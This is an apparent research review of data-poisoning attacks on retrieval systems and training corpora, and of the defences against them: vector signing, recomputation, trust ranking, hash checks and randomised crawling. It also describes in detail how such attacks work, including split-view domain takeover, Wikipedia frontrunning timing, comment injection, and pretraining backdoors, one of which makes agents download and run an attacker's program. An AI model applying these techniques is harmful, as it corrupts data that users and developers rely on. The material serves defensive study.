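The stricter check worked well here because the note was on an unrelated subject, and 2.56 degrees was seldom enough to bring it into the top three. It would be less effective against a rival page on the same subject. The test also assumes that the note got past the reviewers, which is plausible for a sentence that looks like routine housekeeping. Most of the lost answers became refusals, so the benefits agency's assistant would tell claimants that it has no information about a grant they could still claim.

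### Checking the compressed codes

Under the proposed remedy for compressed indexes, the verifier computes a passage's vector from its text, compresses it with a codebook from a trusted source, and compares the result with the stored codes. Compression removes most small rounding differences between the two machines because their numbers round to the same level.

Occasionally a number falls almost exactly between two levels. If the boundary is at 0.105, the publisher's machine might compute 0.10499998 and round down, while the verifier's computes 0.10500002 and rounds up. The verifier therefore marks its own result as ambiguous when it is very close to a boundary, and for those results it also accepts the neighbouring code. Any other difference fails the check. The verifier then replaces the publisher's codes with its own, so the publisher cannot gain anything from the ambiguous cases. Without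 this replacement, an attacker could still hijack up to 0.16% of questions at the settings the researchers recommend.

In tests on a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and a Raspberry Pi, this method accepted every honest vector. It also caught all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack. Product quantisation made the tolerance check useless, but this method needed little or no allowance for ambiguity there because the coarse codes hide small differences.

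A verifier could overwrite the codes without comparing them first. This would protect the search equally well, but nobody would find out if the publisher had shipped bad vectors. An agency would want to know, because whoever altered the vectors may have altered other things.

The extra work is mainly computing every vector again. An Apple M2 laptop took 277 seconds to do this for the 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM, and 966 seconds for 5,000 documents with the larger BGE-M3. At those speeds, the benefits agency's 70,000 passages would take about six minutes with MiniLM or nearly four hours with BGE-M3, either of which fits into a nightly build.

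Checking passages is harder on a small device that is also running a language model. Checking eight passages a second on the Raspberry Pi's main processor slowed the model by 23–31%. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, moved this work to a Hailo-8L, an add-on chip for AI calculations, the slowdown fell to 1.3%.

The chip produced identical vectors every time, which would allow an exact comparison. But the researchers tested only one chip, so they do not know whether a publisher's chip would give the same bits as a user's. The chip's vectors also differ so much from ordinary ones that a verifier comparing the two kinds would need a tolerance of about 38 degrees. An attack that changed vectors within that tolerance reduced correct answers from 75% to 35%. For now, the safe choice is to search only with vectors that the device computed itself.

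Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested code checking only on simple indexes. Many production databases add a graph of links between nearby vectors to speed up searches, and an attacker who altered those links could hide a passage without changing its codes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also used only English documents and did not study attackers who change the text and the vectors together. They measured the allowance for ambiguity on their own samples, so an agency would have to measure it again for its own machines and models.

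### Signing each vector, or rebuilding the index

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes VectorPin, which signs each vector individually. The signed label, called a "pin", contains the hash of the source text, the hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. A program can check the pin whenever the search returns a passage, and it reports separately whether the vector, the text or the model is wrong. If the contractor with the database password moves the heating-grant vector, the vector's hash no longer matches the one in the pin.

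This fills a gap. Wanger surveyed seven widely used vector stores and found none with a built-in check on the vectors. Wanger was concerned about an insider hiding stolen data inside vectors. Statistical detectors caught many such changes but missed small rotations. A pin would catch those too, because any change breaks it.

A pin shows only that someone with the key approved this text and this vector together. An attacker who steals the key, or controls the build machine when it signs the pins, can get a valid pin for a tampered vector. Someone can also copy a record and its pin into another collection, unless the publisher included the record's identity in the pin. Pins also can't show that a whole record is missing. VectorPin's software page lists it as an alpha, or early test, version. VectorPin may also need adjusting for Qdrant, whose rescaling can change the hash of a vector that no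 one has tampered with.

The agency can deal with the dishonest publisher more directly by rebuilding the index from the signed text, ignoring any vectors it receives and computing its own. This matters most for ready-made datasets that include vectors. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted malicious vectors near the centres of clusters in three such public datasets. At least one planted vector reached the top ten results for 94–99% of questions, although the attack targeted no particular question.

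Rebuilding the index from the same vectors left the planted vectors in place, but recomputing the vectors from the text removed the planted ones. Li and colleagues consider recomputing too expensive to do often in production systems, but that objection applies to collections of many millions of documents, not to an agency's 70,000 passages. The text that came with the planted vectors stays in the corpus, so it still needs screening.

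| Problem | Signed snapshot, checked on loading | VectorPin, checked on each search | Vectors recomputed from signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor changes a vector in the live database | Missed | Caught | Caught at the next check |
| Publisher signs a dishonest vector | Missed | Missed | Caught, or replaced |
| Record missing from the published files | Caught | Missed | Caught, if the check covers the full signed list |
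| Honest vector for false text | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A rebuilt index may return different results from the original. When Suzuki moved the document system to a different GPU model, the retrieved passages changed for 126 of 776 items, partly because the machine read some scanned pages differently. One common search program returned different results for three of 33 queries after an identical rebuild. Two offices could therefore get different answers from the same signed text, although rebuilding does not make the index less safe. The agency can avoid this by building the index once and distributing it, with the GPU model and software versions in the manifest.

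Distributing one index means trusting the machine that built it. The agency could have a second machine, with a different administrator, recompute the vectors from the approved text and compare the codes before anyone signs the snapshot. An attacker would then have to control both machines to get a vector that doesn't match the approved text into it.

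## What if the data was false or malicious when it was signed?

A second machine can confirm that each vector matches its text, but this check also passes when the text is wrong. Suppose a publishing officer at the benefits agency changes the heating-grant deadline from 31 March to 1 March and signs the next snapshot. The provenance record is accurate and the signature is valid, but the assistant turns away people who could still claim.

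The same thing can happen without a dishonest official if an intruder has already edited the council's page or someone at the council has mistyped the date. To find the error, someone has to compare the date with a source outside the record, such as the council's formal decision on the grant, because checking a hash or a signature doesn't include that comparison.

### The signed poisoning test

In their October 2026 tests on the Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much damage false text can do in a correctly signed pack. They picked 30 questions that a small language model had answered correctly from the clean pack of 950 passages. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it with the publisher's current key.

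The search returned false passages for all 30 questions. On average, they filled 2.9 of the three places in the model's input. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times, and gave a different answer once.

Three further checks on the search results and the answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. The first rejects a question if no passage is similar enough to it, but the false passages repeated the questions and so scored far above the cut-off. The second looks for the answer's wording in the retrieved passages, and it caught one planted answer. The third uses a model to estimate the probability that the answer follows from the passages. That probability averaged 92% for the planted answers, and the check rejected none of them, because they did follow from the false passages. Such checks are meant to catch answers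 that a model makes up, but here the model was repeating the passages it was given.

The false passages made up about 14% of the new pack, and the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work. That share is a smaller limitation, because other attacks have succeeded with one text per question in much larger collections. A more serious limitation is that the passages followed a template, so an editor looking through the pack might well have noticed them.

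### Outsiders and insiders

RAGShield, which first appeared in April 2026, is a defence for government assistants. It admits a document to the corpus only if the document has a valid signed statement of its origin. It also sorts sources into trust tiers, and its search favours passages from the higher tiers.

In RAGShield's tests, the origin check by itself stopped outsiders because they had no signing key. But 8–11% of attacks by insiders, who had a key, succeeded, about the same as with no defence. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which proposes a defence for stores that continuously take in new text, cites the insider result as a reason not to admit documents based on provenance alone.

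Insiders who edited existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time. An edited page has an advantage over a new one because it replaces the correct version, which would otherwise compete with it in the search results.

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen at a real agency. The corpus had only 500 passages, and the tests simulated both the signatures and the rival defences. The attacks also seldom worked even without a defence, so no defence could improve the results much. But the main finding hardly depends on the numbers, since checking for a valid signature cannot exclude someone who can make one.

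*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used British building regulations to test a filter that removes any document not on an approved list. The filter removed the planted documents with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. However, because it doesn't judge the content, it would also remove a genuine amendment that nobody had listed yet.

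Text could also get round the filter in He's tests. The system had built a knowledge graph from the documents, and the graph's descriptions did not record their source. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through those descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could measure this. Planted text reached the model in the same way. The agency should therefore check documents before it builds anything from them.

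A forged amendment is believable because official rules do change. In three cases with planted notices of fake amendments, all 18 answers repeated the notices, often while still giving the correct figure. A claimant who read such an answer would have to work out which rule applied.

### Ranking sources by trust

Trust tiers offer something less drastic than a yes-or-no check, but the weights are hard to set. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a ranking of this kind in the memory of an AI agent. Leaving out its smaller terms, the score of a stored note m for a question q was

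score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m)

where sim is the similarity between note and question, τ is a trust value for the channel the note came through, and w_s and w_t set how much each counts. Web pages and other untrusted channels had a trust value of 0, and internal conversations had 0.7. An internal note therefore outranks an untrusted one unless the untrusted note's lead in similarity is greater than

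0.7 · w_t / w_s

With the system's default weights (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi planted three false notes for each of 120 questions and phrased them like the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Turning on the trust ranking raised it only to 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, but the search now shut out untrusted notes completely. In another test, with no attack and with the genuine answers coming through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86% without the trust ranking to 4% with it.

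The benefits agency could easily run into this problem, because the council's page is the only source for the heating-grant deadline. Suppose the agency gives the page a trust value of 0 and its own leaflets 0.7. When a claimant asks about the deadline, the similarity is 0.80 for the council's page and 0.40 for a general leaflet on heating costs. With the default weights, the page scores 0.48 and the leaflet 0.345. With the stronger weights, the page drops to 0.36 and the leaflet rises to 0.425. If the agency has enough leaflets like that one, the deadline never reaches the assistant.

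Karunanidhi, whose company makes the system, suggests limiting how many retrieved passages may come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. Such a limit would not stop the dishonest publishing officer, because the officer's pages have a high trust value. Ranking by trust would also move the false deadline toward the top of the results.

### Numbers that vectors barely register

Some defences look for passages whose vectors stand out from the rest. They do badly against an insider who changes one figure, because a vector mainly represents what a passage is about. The later version of RAGShield examined this weakness using documents from the IRS, the US tax authority. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 produced a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original, an angle of about one degree. A defence that relied on vectors missed 82% of 430 attacks that changed dollar amounts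 in the documents.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), an unrelated design with a similar name, reports the same limitation and recommends also checking the figures themselves, as the later RAGShield does. A program finds the dollar amounts and percentages in a document, identifies what each refers to, and compares them with figures for the same thing in other passages. If three passages put a deduction at $15,000 and a new one puts it at $15,500, RAGShield blocks the new passage.

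This caught all 430 attacks, but the test favoured it. The program had found 199 distinct figures in the IRS documents, and the attacks changed only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. The program could not have checked the other 113, because each appeared in only one passage. The benefits agency tends to state a rule once, so the program would often be unable to check its rules either.

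An attacker who knew how the program worked could also disguise a figure. In a separate test, 43 of 139 disguised figures got past the program. These were written in words, shortened to something like "$15.5K", or given as a percentage of last year's amount. Some of these disguises would also make it harder for the assistant to repeat the false figure. The program doesn't look for dates, so it would need new rules to protect the heating-grant deadline.

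RAGShield raised no false alarms on 100 general passages, but none of them contained government figures, so the test is not much use to an agency. Honest changes to figures are harder to handle, because when a benefit rises in April, the first page with the new rate contradicts every older page. RAGShield uses a calendar of expected changes and flags any change made at another time, so an insider can avoid being flagged by waiting until April to enter a false figure.

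### Comparing pages with an authoritative source

The agency would do better to compare each page with the document that sets the rule than with other pages. It could keep a table of the few hundred rates and dates that matter most, with the law or decision behind each one. A program would compare every new or edited page with the table and hold back any page that differs. A real rate increase in April would then pass once someone had entered the new rate in the table.

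The people who maintain the table should not be the ones who publish pages, so that the dishonest officer cannot change both. They should also enter each value from the original decision, because five web pages that copied the same press release will agree even if it was wrong.

Councils make the original decisions about the heating grant, so the agency could ask a named contact at each council to confirm its dates once a year. This would catch an intruder's edit to the council's website, but not a mistake that the contact repeats.

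A table works for numbers and dates, but it helps less with a false sentence such as "students cannot claim", which has no figure to look up.

### Screening the text automatically

Screening software could in principle read every sentence, but most of it looks for hidden instructions rather than false facts. The system that Karunanidhi tested screens each note before storing it. In its best configuration, it caught 83% of the notes in one test set of hidden instructions to a model. It refused none of the 360 false notes, which were ordinary sentences with a wrong fact in them. One listed a user's number of music playlists as 15 when it was really 20. The system could have recognised that error only if it already had the right number.

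A screen can instead compare a new passage with the text already in the store. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried this with a small model that judges whether one text contradicts another. Its AUROC was 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This means that, given one passage with a falsified fact and one harmless passage, the model rated the false one as more contradictory only about 18% of the time.

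The model went wrong because it relied on shared words. "Claims for the winter heating grant close on 1 March" has almost the same words as the sentence with the correct date, so the model scores the two as agreeing. A harmless passage in new wording shares fewer words with the existing text and can seem more suspicious. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because the agency would then have to distrust every passage that agrees with its existing guidance.

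The researchers also searched directly for near-copies with small edits. This method scored 0.998, but an attacker can avoid it by rewriting the whole passage. It would also flag honest corrections, because a page with this year's rate is usually last year's page with one number changed. It seems better suited to choosing pages for a person to read than to rejecting pages automatically.

A larger model might spot contradictions better. The benefits agency should test any such screen on its own documents and count how many good passages it holds back, because the small model held back a harmless addition in the November update tests.

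He used a similar model at a later stage to compare each answer with the evidence it cited. In the main tests, the model never detected a contradiction. When it could not confirm an answer, the system withheld that answer. Attacks seldom succeeded, but every version of the system with this check refused to answer 69–80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy on clean data fell by up to 74 percentage points. Buyers of such a defence should ask for the refusal rate as well as the attack success rate.

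### Approval by two people

If two people have to approve each change, a dishonest officer needs an accomplice and a thief has to steal two accounts, but only if software enforces the rule. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on 1 June 2026 that began with a Red Hat employee's stolen account on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The attacker added malicious code to several projects without code review. Red Hat's release process then published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance.

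The benefits agency can guard against false or malicious data by having the verifier reject any snapshot that lacks two editors' signatures. The rule should also cover new passages, which needed only one key in the November design by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis.

The second editor also has to read the changes before approving them. It would help to show only the changed sentences, with every changed number or date marked, and to ask the second editor to look up each marked value in the source and enter it independently. A program can then compare the two editors' entries.

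None of these studies measured how often a second reader catches a false figure. Approval by two people is still the most promising of these measures against a single insider, because it doesn't depend on the false text looking unusual. It doesn't help if both editors check the figure against the council's page and that page is wrong.

### Do signed records identify the insider?

Defenders of signing can reply that it is useful because only a few people can get false text into the corpus, and the record will show which of them did it. In their view, signing was never meant to prove that anything is true.

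There is fairly good evidence that signing limits who could have added false or malicious data. RAGShield's origin check stopped outsiders. Software publishing has seen a similar benefit, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for records of how software was built. An attacker can register a package with a misleading name, but cannot produce a record that ties it to the genuine project's code. At the benefits agency, signing might reduce the suspects from anyone who can submit a document to the dozen people and programs with a key.

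The claim that the record will identify the culprit has less support. On 11 May 2026, an attacker with no position in the TanStack project, a set of JavaScript libraries, produced 84 malicious packages with valid provenance. According to SLSA, the attacker submitted a proposed change whose code ran inside the project's build system and planted files in a shared store. The genuine release process later loaded those files, and the attacker's code stole the process's temporary signing credential. The records correctly identified the project, the release process and the branch of code, but contained nothing about the attacker.

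The Red Hat case is closer to what an agency would face. A record based on the stolen account would have pointed to an employee who may have done nothing wrong. So an agency can use a signature to decide whose key or account to investigate first, but it needs other evidence, such as login records, to determine who was using it.

The same applies to sources. If an intruder changes the council's page, the agency's record traces the data to the council, but only the council can find out who edited the page. None of these studies tested whether insiders behave better when they know their names are on their changes, though some probably would.

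The TanStack attack left evidence outside the provenance records, because both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The benefits agency could set a similar alert for any snapshot that comes from a failed or unscheduled build.

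## What can be guaranteed about data collected from the open web?

A company that trains a language model on billions of web pages can't check each one with its source, the way the benefits agency can phone the council to check a deadline. Nobody at the company will even read most of the pages. Hashes and signatures can protect a page only from the moment somebody captures it, so whether the page was sound when it was captured depends on who could edit it before then.

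This affects the agency because the model it buys was trained on data of this kind, and its own page fetcher collects council pages in much the same way.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The pictures would take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage people from republishing them. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the list was made. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes a picture in the meantime, so the downloader gets something different from what the maker of the list saw.

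The founding study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), examined domain names, which people rent rather than own. When the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what every address under it returns. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M.

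Older datasets are more vulnerable because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000. Collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year, and some of the sites had disappeared before the list was ready.

The attack is useful only if people still download the pictures, so the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only a "not found" message. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. The model put the chosen picture in the wrong category for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a filter for sexual content wrongly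 flagged a harmless picture for 90% of the targets.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the CC3M dataset, the one real match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. An attacker who changed only a few pictures on a small site could have escaped that search.

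### Which datasets have hashes, and what the checks cost

The obvious remedy is to publish a hash of each picture with its address, so that the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Reviewers of the 2023 study objected that the attack worked only where this standard protection was missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it.

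After researchers contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images to their datasets. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets that came out after the study was first released (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

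Publishing hashes does not mean that anyone checks them. Two older collections of celebrity faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found that only one per collection could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run the check as a separate step.

A hash also shows only whether a file matches the version it was computed from. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody had kept the original LAION-400M image files, so if an attacker had already replaced an image, a hash computed from a later download would match the replacement.

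The main drawback of a hash check is that it also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website shrinks a picture, crops it, or saves it again in a smaller format. About 175 million LAION-400M images, or 43%, had changed when the researchers first downloaded them, five months after the dataset's release. They counted these with a model that compares what pictures look like. A hash check would probably have rejected even more, because it also rejects pictures that look the same but have different bytes.

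An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled roughly 200,000 images in that dataset, so a strict hash check would have discarded about 850 changed images for each one the attacker could have controlled. The figures for CC3M, for which the researchers did have original files, are similar. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

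LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional. The researchers say this is because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Perceptual hashes would keep more of the data because they stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but an attacker can design a harmful picture to match one.

The NSA and its partners suggest that a list's maintainers periodically download the data again, inspect whatever has changed, and remove it or flag it for review. This could keep many items whose changes are harmless, but someone has to judge the changes, and LAION-400M alone had 175 million after five months.

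The benefits agency avoids split-view poisoning because it saves the text of each council page and searches the saved copies. It would be exposed if it kept only a list of approved addresses and fetched the pages again for every build.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to crawl its live site, so developers use the full copies that it publishes. For the English edition, copying starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism on the site within minutes, so a malicious edit has little chance of reaching a training set unless the attacker makes it just before the copying program reaches the page. This attack is called frontrunning.

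Suppose someone changes a date in an article at 08:50, the program copies the article at 09:00, and a volunteer corrects it at 09:05. Readers of the site could see the error for 15 minutes. Everyone who trains a model on that month's copy gets the error, no matter when they download it, because the correction appears only in the next copy.

The attacker has to predict when the program will reach the article. At the time of the study, the program went through articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the time could be estimated as

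t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

where t₀ is the start of the new copying run, t′₀ is the start of the previous run, and t′ is when the program reached the article in the previous run. If it took nine hours to reach the article last time, it will take about nine hours again. Wikipedia publishes the start times. It doesn't publish t′, but Carlini and colleagues could work it out by checking which edits had made it into the copy. Most of their predictions for the next run were within about 30 minutes.

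Roughly a third of corrections to Wikipedia took more than an hour, which left enough time for false text to be copied into a snapshot before it was removed. Under cautious assumptions, an attacker could have got false text into an estimated 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied.

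The researchers made no edits themselves, so these are estimates from the public edit history. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to vandalise thousands of articles in one day, but an attacker targeting one article could try again with every new copy of Wikipedia.

The benefits agency's fetcher has the same weakness if it visits the council's site at 02:14 every night. An intruder could post the wrong heating-grant deadline at 02:00 and restore the right one at 02:30. The council might never notice, but the agency would have saved the wrong date.

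### Poison in the comments

A split-view attack requires a lapsed domain, and a frontrunning attack requires a page that anyone can edit. Most of the web meets neither condition, but many pages let strangers comment on an article even though they can't edit it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked how much of the text in such comments ends up in training data.

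Their analysis, HalfLife, splits the comment's journey into three steps and multiplies the probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

These are the chance that the page accepts comments, the chance that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The researchers estimated them from pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive, and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The last three stages in this table together make up the filtering step:

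| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes basic rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| Page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a false comment can pass because the article above it is well written. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much below the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments.

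An attempt to poison a page picked at random has a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider this feasible with automated posting. But a sensible attacker would target only pages with comments, where about 4% of attempts would succeed, so 6,300 comments would be enough.

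Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. The researchers counted every page that showed comments, but fewer than a quarter of such pages had forms that accept comments without an account. They replaced existing comments in stored pages, so their text never had to get past a spam filter or a moderator. They posted comments only on their own test sites, which ran the blogging software WordPress with its default settings and accepted anonymous comments. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and large AI companies may use stricter ones.

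HalfLife is also useful for ruling out attacks. Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Advertisements usually load after the crawler has saved the page.

Developers could remove comments before training, which would close this route but also lose a lot of genuine conversation. They could also keep the comments but filter them more strictly, or give less weight to pages that let anyone post. The benefits agency loses nothing by removing comments, because its claimants don't need answers based on what a stranger wrote under a council's news item.

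### How many pages does an attacker need?

The target of 250 pages comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

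The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but this didn't weaken the effect.

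If an attacker can poison a model with a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset, collecting more data offers no protection and gives attackers more places to plant their text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the HalfLife tests averaged fewer than 40 words, so these results do not show that 250 blog comments can take over a commercial chatbot. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can also remove gibberish. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, compared with 65% for ordinary sentences that praised one brand over another.

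Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

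Hu, Hu and colleagues studied later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with up to four billion parameters on web text that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when they saw the trigger.

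In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in ordinary work at that company. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. Clean training had not removed the backdoor, and ordinary tests of the agent's abilities did not reveal it.

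That dose was about 500,000 documents. The researchers tried smaller doses only with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. In a comparable run at the full dose, that trigger had worked for 20% of requests. With 2,500 documents, it worked for 1.4%. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and a dose 20 times as large did slightly worse. But the attack rarely worked even with ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, so planting a harmful action that lasts seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least in models of this size.

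At the HalfLife rates, getting 500,000 poisoned pages into a dataset would take about 12.6 million comments on pages that accept them. Moderators would be more likely to notice that many comments than 6,300.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with size. Graf and colleagues tested a milder effect, a general preference for one brand over another, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model favoured the planted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After assistant training, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points, and less of the effect remained in larger models than in smaller ones. One possible reason is that training on ordinary conversations overwrites a general preference, but those conversations almost never contain the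 trigger for a backdoor. Neither study used models close to the size of today's commercial ones.

### Deliberate poison in real archives

The 2022 search for attacks found none, but some website owners now deliberately feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that these owners use. Two trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes.

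They found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, and one trap page in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset made from it. They followed the text only as far as the datasets, so nobody knows whether any model learned from it. The 564 documents also aren't a backdoor like the one in the 2025 study, which needed hundreds of documents with the same trigger.

About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, broken logic or misused functions, but 93.6% passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph of the traps' text raised its pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters checked whether the text looked well formed, so a developer can't rely on them to catch false content.

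### Why a crawled page has no original to check

The maker of an image list once saw each picture, so there is an original version to hash. By contrast, NSA and its partners acknowledge that for data from a general crawl "there are no original curated views" to which anyone could attach hashes. Common Crawl can hash the pages its crawler received, but a page may already contain a planted comment by then.

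The agencies do not recommend crawled datasets for organisations that lack the resources to check them, at least until there are better ways to establish trust. They call the filtering done by developers of large models a "best-effort endeavor". The benefits agency can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can ask how the supplier filters the data and what tests show that the filters work.

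### Random timing and delayed release

Frontrunning is the easiest of these attacks to make harder. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order, an attacker would have to keep the false text up for the whole run. When volunteers need Δ hours to find vandalism and the run takes T hours, the share of articles protected is about

1 − Δ/T

If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to find and the run lasts 24 hours, that comes to about 90%. Detection times vary a lot, though, and an attacker would choose articles that few people watch.

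The other option is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections made since before publishing. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the published copy as waiting five minutes. Only corrections from trusted editors should be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove true statements.

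With little extra work, the benefits agency's fetcher could visit each council page at a random hour, return a day later, and pass the page on only if the two copies match. This would keep out a false deadline that an intruder posts for half an hour. A false edit that stays up for a week would still get through, and a genuine correction would arrive a day late unless an editor approved it by hand.

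### Agreement among independent sites

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a crawled item only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA and its partners recommend the same. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of sites and a developer accepts a claim only when three randomly chosen sites agree. If the sites are independent, the chance that the attacker controls all three is one in a million.

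Real sites are seldom independent. One automated program can post the same claim under thousands of articles. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments in the HalfLife sample, so a method of posting that works on one of them may work on many. A developer should at least ignore comments and count only sites with different owners.

The rule also discards true facts that only one site publishes, such as the heating-grant deadline. It could accept last year's date if three charities had forgotten to update their pages. Requiring agreement works better for general knowledge, where important facts usually appear in many places.

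### Archived copies

The surest protection against split-view poisoning is to distribute the images themselves instead of a list of URLs. At least one large dataset, YFCC100M, is distributed this way, but storage costs, copyright and privacy make this unrealistic for most others.

Where an archive has captured a page several times, a developer can compare the versions. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages that gained new comments between crawls. For Wikipedia, a developer could also use the public edit history to find and replace articles whose copied version a volunteer later reverted. This works even years after the copy was released.

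For ordinary pages, a difference between versions is weak evidence of tampering, because legitimate pages also change often and by any amount. A new page has no earlier version to compare. An archive can capture a false page as easily as a true one, so its copy shows only what the site served on a certain date. That may be enough to settle a dispute for the benefits agency. If the council denies ever publishing 30 April as the deadline, an outside archive's copy is better evidence than the agency's own.

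### Pages signed by their publishers

A publisher could sign each page with its own key, for example with a C2PA credential, and a crawler could keep the signature with the text. This would help against split-view poisoning, because someone who buys a lapsed domain doesn't get the old owner's key.

But the crawler has to know which key to expect. The certificate behind a browser's padlock shows only who controls the domain now, so it doesn't solve this problem. When Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains for their study, they obtained valid certificates for all of them. A dataset's maintainers could record each publisher's key when they first list a page and reject later versions signed with any other key. They would then need a way to handle publishers that replace their keys for legitimate reasons.

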